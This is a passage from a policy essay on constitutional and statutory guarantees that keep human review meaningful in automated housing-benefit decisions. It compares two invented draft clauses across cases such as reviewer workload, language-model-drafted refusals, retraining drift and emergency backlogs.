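The tenant can challenge her own refusal, but she cannot tell that the official who approved it had three times as many files as last year. A tenants' association or an ombudsman is better placed to bring a case about workload, provided the guarantee gives them standing. The reviewers will notice the increase first, so the law should also let them report it to the ombudsman without asking their manager.

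If a reviewer approves 1,200 refusals a day without enough time to review them, that makes 264,000 doubtful decisions over 220 working days. A rule that made all of them void would give a court a strong reason to find no breach. A more realistic remedy would be for the court to order the authority to restore the earlier conditions and reopen cases on request.

The principle belongs in the constitution because a later parliament can repeal an ordinary statute. The thresholds, such as median reading times, can stay in a statute. They will need correction as offices learn what they can measure, and that should not require a referendum.

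### Two drafts

The following clauses are illustrations made up to compare the two approaches, not published proposals, and the dates and thresholds are invented. They have the same exceptions and the same starting date, so they differ only in what they protect. Draft A protects legal texts:

> No later law or regulation may reduce the powers to make, check or reconsider individual administrative decisions that the law reserved to humans on 1 January 2027. An exception is lawful only if it is necessary to protect people's rights or another important public interest, and no milder measure would achieve that aim. Saving money alone does not justify an exception.

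Draft B also protects practice:

> Draft A applies. An authority must also preserve the practical ability of the humans who hold these powers to reach a different result. Every year it must publish the median time per file, the share of proposed outcomes that reviewers changed and the share of appeals that succeeded. If any figure falls more than a quarter below its 2027 level, the authority must restore the earlier conditions, unless an independent test shows that reviewers still find at least as large a share of planted mistakes as in 2027. The exceptions in Draft A also apply to these duties.

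Part of Draft B's approach has support in the literature. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues for a continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective, including the reviewers' performance, competence, knowledge and moral character. A court would find moral character hard to examine, which is one reason Draft B uses planted mistakes instead.

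Levitina also wants organisations to tell people how far a human took part in a decision. A benefits office could comply by stating on the refusal letter how long the reviewer spent on the case. Knowing that an official considered the case for 24 seconds might help the tenant's appeal more than a page about the algorithm would.

### From 72 seconds to 24

Suppose the law requires an official to approve every refusal the software proposes. One reviewer handles 400 files in an eight-hour day, so she has 72 seconds for each. The office then dismisses two of her colleagues and gives her their files, which leaves her with 1,200 files a day and 24 seconds for each.

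The statute is unchanged. The reviewer has the same power to reject a proposal, and her name still appears on the letter. Draft A doesn't cover the reduction, because no law or regulation caused it.

Draft B detects this change because time per file has fallen by two-thirds. The office can still try to show that faster review has done no harm. If reviewers found 20 of 100 planted mistakes in 2027 and now find seven, the office fails the test and has to bring back two reviewers.

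But this only restores the 72 seconds, at which she missed 80 of 100 mistakes. Critics of non-regression can fairly object that it preserves poor procedures along with good ones. Draft B could avoid this by requiring a minimum result, such as reviewers finding at least half of the planted mistakes. A result is a better minimum than a number of minutes, because research has not established how much time a reviewer needs. A minimum result would also make Draft B more than a non-regression guarantee, since an office that has always reviewed badly would have to improve.

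None of the three indicators proves anything alone:

| Indicator | A fall may mean | It may also mean | How an office could hide a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per file | Reviewers no longer read the documents | A better screen shows them the same facts faster | Staff leave files open over lunch |
| Share of outcomes changed | Reviewers approve whatever the software proposes | The software makes fewer mistakes | Reviewers change trivial details, such as payment dates |
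| Success on appeal | Officials reject good objections | First decisions have improved | Officials concede small amounts and count them as successes |

For example, if the software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers find 60% of its mistakes, they change 3% of outcomes. If a new version is wrong in 1% of cases and reviewers still find 60% of its mistakes, they change 0.6%. The indicator has fallen by 80%, although nobody has lost any authority. Under Draft B, a fall in the indicator therefore leads to a test, not directly to a finding that the office has broken the law.

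The success rate on appeal can also rise when review gets worse. When the reviewer's time falls to 24 seconds, more bad refusals reach tenants, so a larger share of appeals may succeed. Draft B responds only to falls, so this rise would count as an improvement.

An office can increase the time spent reviewing each file by removing people from most cases. If it automates 300 of the reviewer's 400 files, her time for each of the remaining 100 quadruples to 288 seconds, but the other 300 get no human review. Draft A would prevent this where the law had reserved those files to humans. Where the law had left the choice to the office, neither draft would cover the change, so the office should also have to publish how many cases reach a person.

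For the six test cases, assume that on 1 January 2027 the housing-benefit statute requires an official to approve every decision on a claim, decide every hardship supplement and reconsider any decision on appeal.

### Automatic grants

Parliament wants software to grant housing benefit immediately whenever a tenant qualifies for everything she has asked for. Officials would still approve refusals.

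Read literally, Draft A treats this as a reduction, because officials lose the power to approve grants. The government could argue that faster payment is an important public interest, but it should not have to defend a law that harms nobody. Draft B contains Draft A, so it has the same problem. Both need an exemption for decisions that give people everything they asked for.

*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, includes a rule that would set the same limit. The system may build a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own". The rule is short and easy to check, but a queue can have the same effect as a refusal. If software pays some tenants today and leaves the others waiting nine months for an official, it has rejected nobody, but some of those waiting may have lost their homes by then.

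A grant to one person can also harm another. If the hardship fund has €100,000 and software pays €200 each to the first 500 applicants, the next applicant gets nothing, however strong her case. The exemption should therefore cover only grants that take nothing from other people. It would cover housing benefit under the formula if the state pays everyone who meets the conditions, but not a supplement from a limited fund.

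### Refusals that a language model writes

Officials used to spend 25 minutes writing each refusal of a hardship supplement. The statute still requires an official to decide, but a language model now reads the file and drafts the refusal, and the official signs it after three minutes.

Draft A doesn't prohibit this. It may even encourage nominal review, because the easiest way to comply with a rule that reserves a power for humans is to keep an official who signs. Any guarantee that protects only legal texts has this serious weakness. The more strictly it forbids removing the official, the stronger the incentive to keep her but cut the time she has for review.

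By Draft B's measure, time per file has fallen by 88%, but if she used to spend 20 of the 25 minutes typing, her time for thinking has fallen only from five minutes to three. The share of outcomes changed cannot be used for comparison here, because in 2027 she had no proposals to change. *The right to human decision* points out that the distinction between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and that hybrids will blur it further.

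The planted mistakes are more useful. The office could give one group of officials the files alone and another group the same files with persuasive but wrong drafts. If the second group refuses many more tenants who deserve the supplement, officials are following the drafts instead of judging the cases themselves. The office could then require officials to record a provisional result before they open the draft, which has helped in experiments with other algorithms. That would use up much of the time the drafts save, but officials would again have to make up their own minds.

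### A model that changes every month

Here a model proposes an amount for each hardship supplement and an official decides. The office retrains the model every month on recent decisions, including those where officials accepted its proposals. No statute changes, so Draft A does not apply. Draft A would also let parliament repeal a duty to validate each new version of the model, because it protects powers over individual decisions and validation concerns the rules behind them. A drafter who wants to cover self-learning systems has to name the power to validate them separately.

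Under Draft B, the office can detect gradual change only if it measures it properly. If the share of proposals that officials change falls by 3% each month, relative to the month before, no single month's fall looks alarming. But after twelve months, the share is 0.97¹² = 0.69 of its original level, a fall of 31%.

Even so, the annual figure would not trigger the test. It includes the early months, when little had changed, so it is only 17.5% below the 2027 level. The last quarter's figure would be 28% below that level and would trigger the test. Quarterly reporting therefore matters more here than a stricter threshold. The fixed reference level also matters, because an office that compared each quarter only with the previous one would never see a large fall.

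The test would then have to show why officials agree with the model more often. The model may have learned from their corrections, or they may have become used to it. If they find fewer planted mistakes than in 2027, the second explanation is more likely.

### From discretion to a fixed rule

Parliament replaces the hardship clause, which allows up to €200 a month, with a fixed payment of €100 for every tenant who is at least two months in arrears. An official still signs each decision but no longer has any choice to make.

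Draft A probably permits this, because the official keeps the power to make the decision and the draft doesn't protect the number of lawful outcomes. Draft B makes things worse by giving false reassurance. Officials will find planted mistakes more easily than before, because counting months of arrears is simpler than judging hardship. But the test measures whether people notice wrong answers, and human judgment under the old clause was valuable partly in cases that had no single right answer.

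Treating every loss of discretion as a reduction in human authority would go too far. Many tenants gain from the reform because they can now claim €100 as a right instead of depending on an official's view of them. Parliament also consists of humans, so one can argue that human authority has moved from the office to the legislature without shrinking.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* rejects that argument for the decisions in its Non-Delegable Core. Humans may write the rules, but when software applies them to circumstances nobody anticipated, the people who wrote the rules have not made the decision. For example, Parliament did not decide to refuse the tenant who is only one month behind but whose landlord has already applied to evict her, because it never considered a case like hers.

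A middle course would let parliament replace discretion with a rule, as long as it left an official some power to depart from the rule in unforeseen cases. This would protect the tenant without stopping the reform. It would also bring back some of the inconsistency that parliament may have wanted to remove, so officials should have to give reasons each time they use the power and publish how often they use it.

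The objection about binding later majorities is also strongest here. If Draft A were part of a constitution, it would protect every human power that was in the statute book on a single day in January, however trivial or outdated. A parliament elected in 2040 might have to prove that a change was necessary before it could stop requiring officials to sign library fines. Allowing justified exceptions helps, but it leaves judges to decide which reforms are necessary.

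The constitution could soften this in two ways. It could list the few powers worth protecting, such as reconsideration on appeal, and leave the rest to ordinary law. Or it could let parliament reduce any power by passing the same law twice, with an election in between. The second method would give voters the final word and still prevent a government from removing human review quickly.

### An emergency with a backlog

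After a flood, 60,000 people claim housing benefit at once. Officials can decide 1,500 claims a week, so the last family would wait 40 weeks. The government proposes to let software make every decision for six months, including refusals, and to suspend appeals to officials.

Both drafts allow exceptions for an important public interest, and paying flood victims quickly is clearly one. The dispute would be about whether milder measures would be enough. If 80% of the claims can succeed in full, software could grant those 48,000 immediately. Officials would have 12,000 left, or eight weeks' work, and could pay the families an advance while they wait. That would achieve most of the aim with officials still approving every refusal, so the government's plan should fail under either draft. Suspending appeals would be especially hard to defend, since rushed automated decisions give people more reason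 to appeal.

If even the milder plan proved too slow, a court could accept automated refusals for a limited period. The exception should end on a fixed date, and everyone refused under it should be able to have their case reviewed by an official afterwards. Draft A would still compare later laws with the law of 1 January 2027, and Draft B would also compare practice with that year, so the emergency would not become the new baseline.

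The government may have caused the backlog. If it cut the number of caseworkers from 40 to 20 before the flood, it should not be able to use the resulting delay as proof that automation is necessary. Draft B would not necessarily have stopped that cut. If the remaining caseworkers spent as long on each file as before, all three indicators would look acceptable while the queue grew. An office could comply with Draft B by making people wait, so offices should also publish waiting times.

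### Software that is fairer than the staff

In a trial, officials wrongly refuse 8% of eligible applicants from the majority population and 14% of those from a minority, while the software wrongly refuses 5% of each group. At these rates, with 8,000 eligible applicants from the majority and 2,000 from the minority each year, officials would make 920 wrongful refusals (640 + 280) and the software would make 500 (400 + 100). Parliament wants to let the software decide claims alone and keep officials only for appeals.

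An absolute guarantee would forbid this. It would leave 420 more people a year without money they are entitled to, in order to protect the authority of the officials who got their cases wrong. The objection that a guarantee would freeze poor procedures in place is hard to answer here, and it is the best reason to allow justified reductions.

Under both drafts, the government could argue that the change is necessary to protect people's right to equal treatment. Its opponents would propose a milder measure, such as showing officials the software's result before they decide. That might not work, because officials could bring back much of the unfairness if they override correct results for minority applicants more often than for others. The government should therefore also test how officials decide with the software's result in front of them. If the software alone does clearly better, both drafts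 should permit the change.

The court should still examine the trial closely. Somebody had to decide which refusals were wrong, and if the office judged them by its own past decisions, the software may only have learned to repeat those decisions. Equal error rates for two groups also don't rule out a higher rate for a third, such as disabled tenants. The office should repeat the comparison after a year of real use, with files that neither the software nor its developers have seen.

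Even good results would justify removing officials only from the first decision. The remaining 500 wrongly refused tenants would still need someone who could correct the result, and the office would need people who could recognise when the software stops being fair. Parliament could move some of the caseworkers to handling appeals and regularly checking sample files. This would reduce one human power and strengthen another, which neither draft explicitly allows. A clause permitting this would be useful, as long as the government had to show that officials in the new role find more of the mistakes that matter to applicants than they did in the old one.
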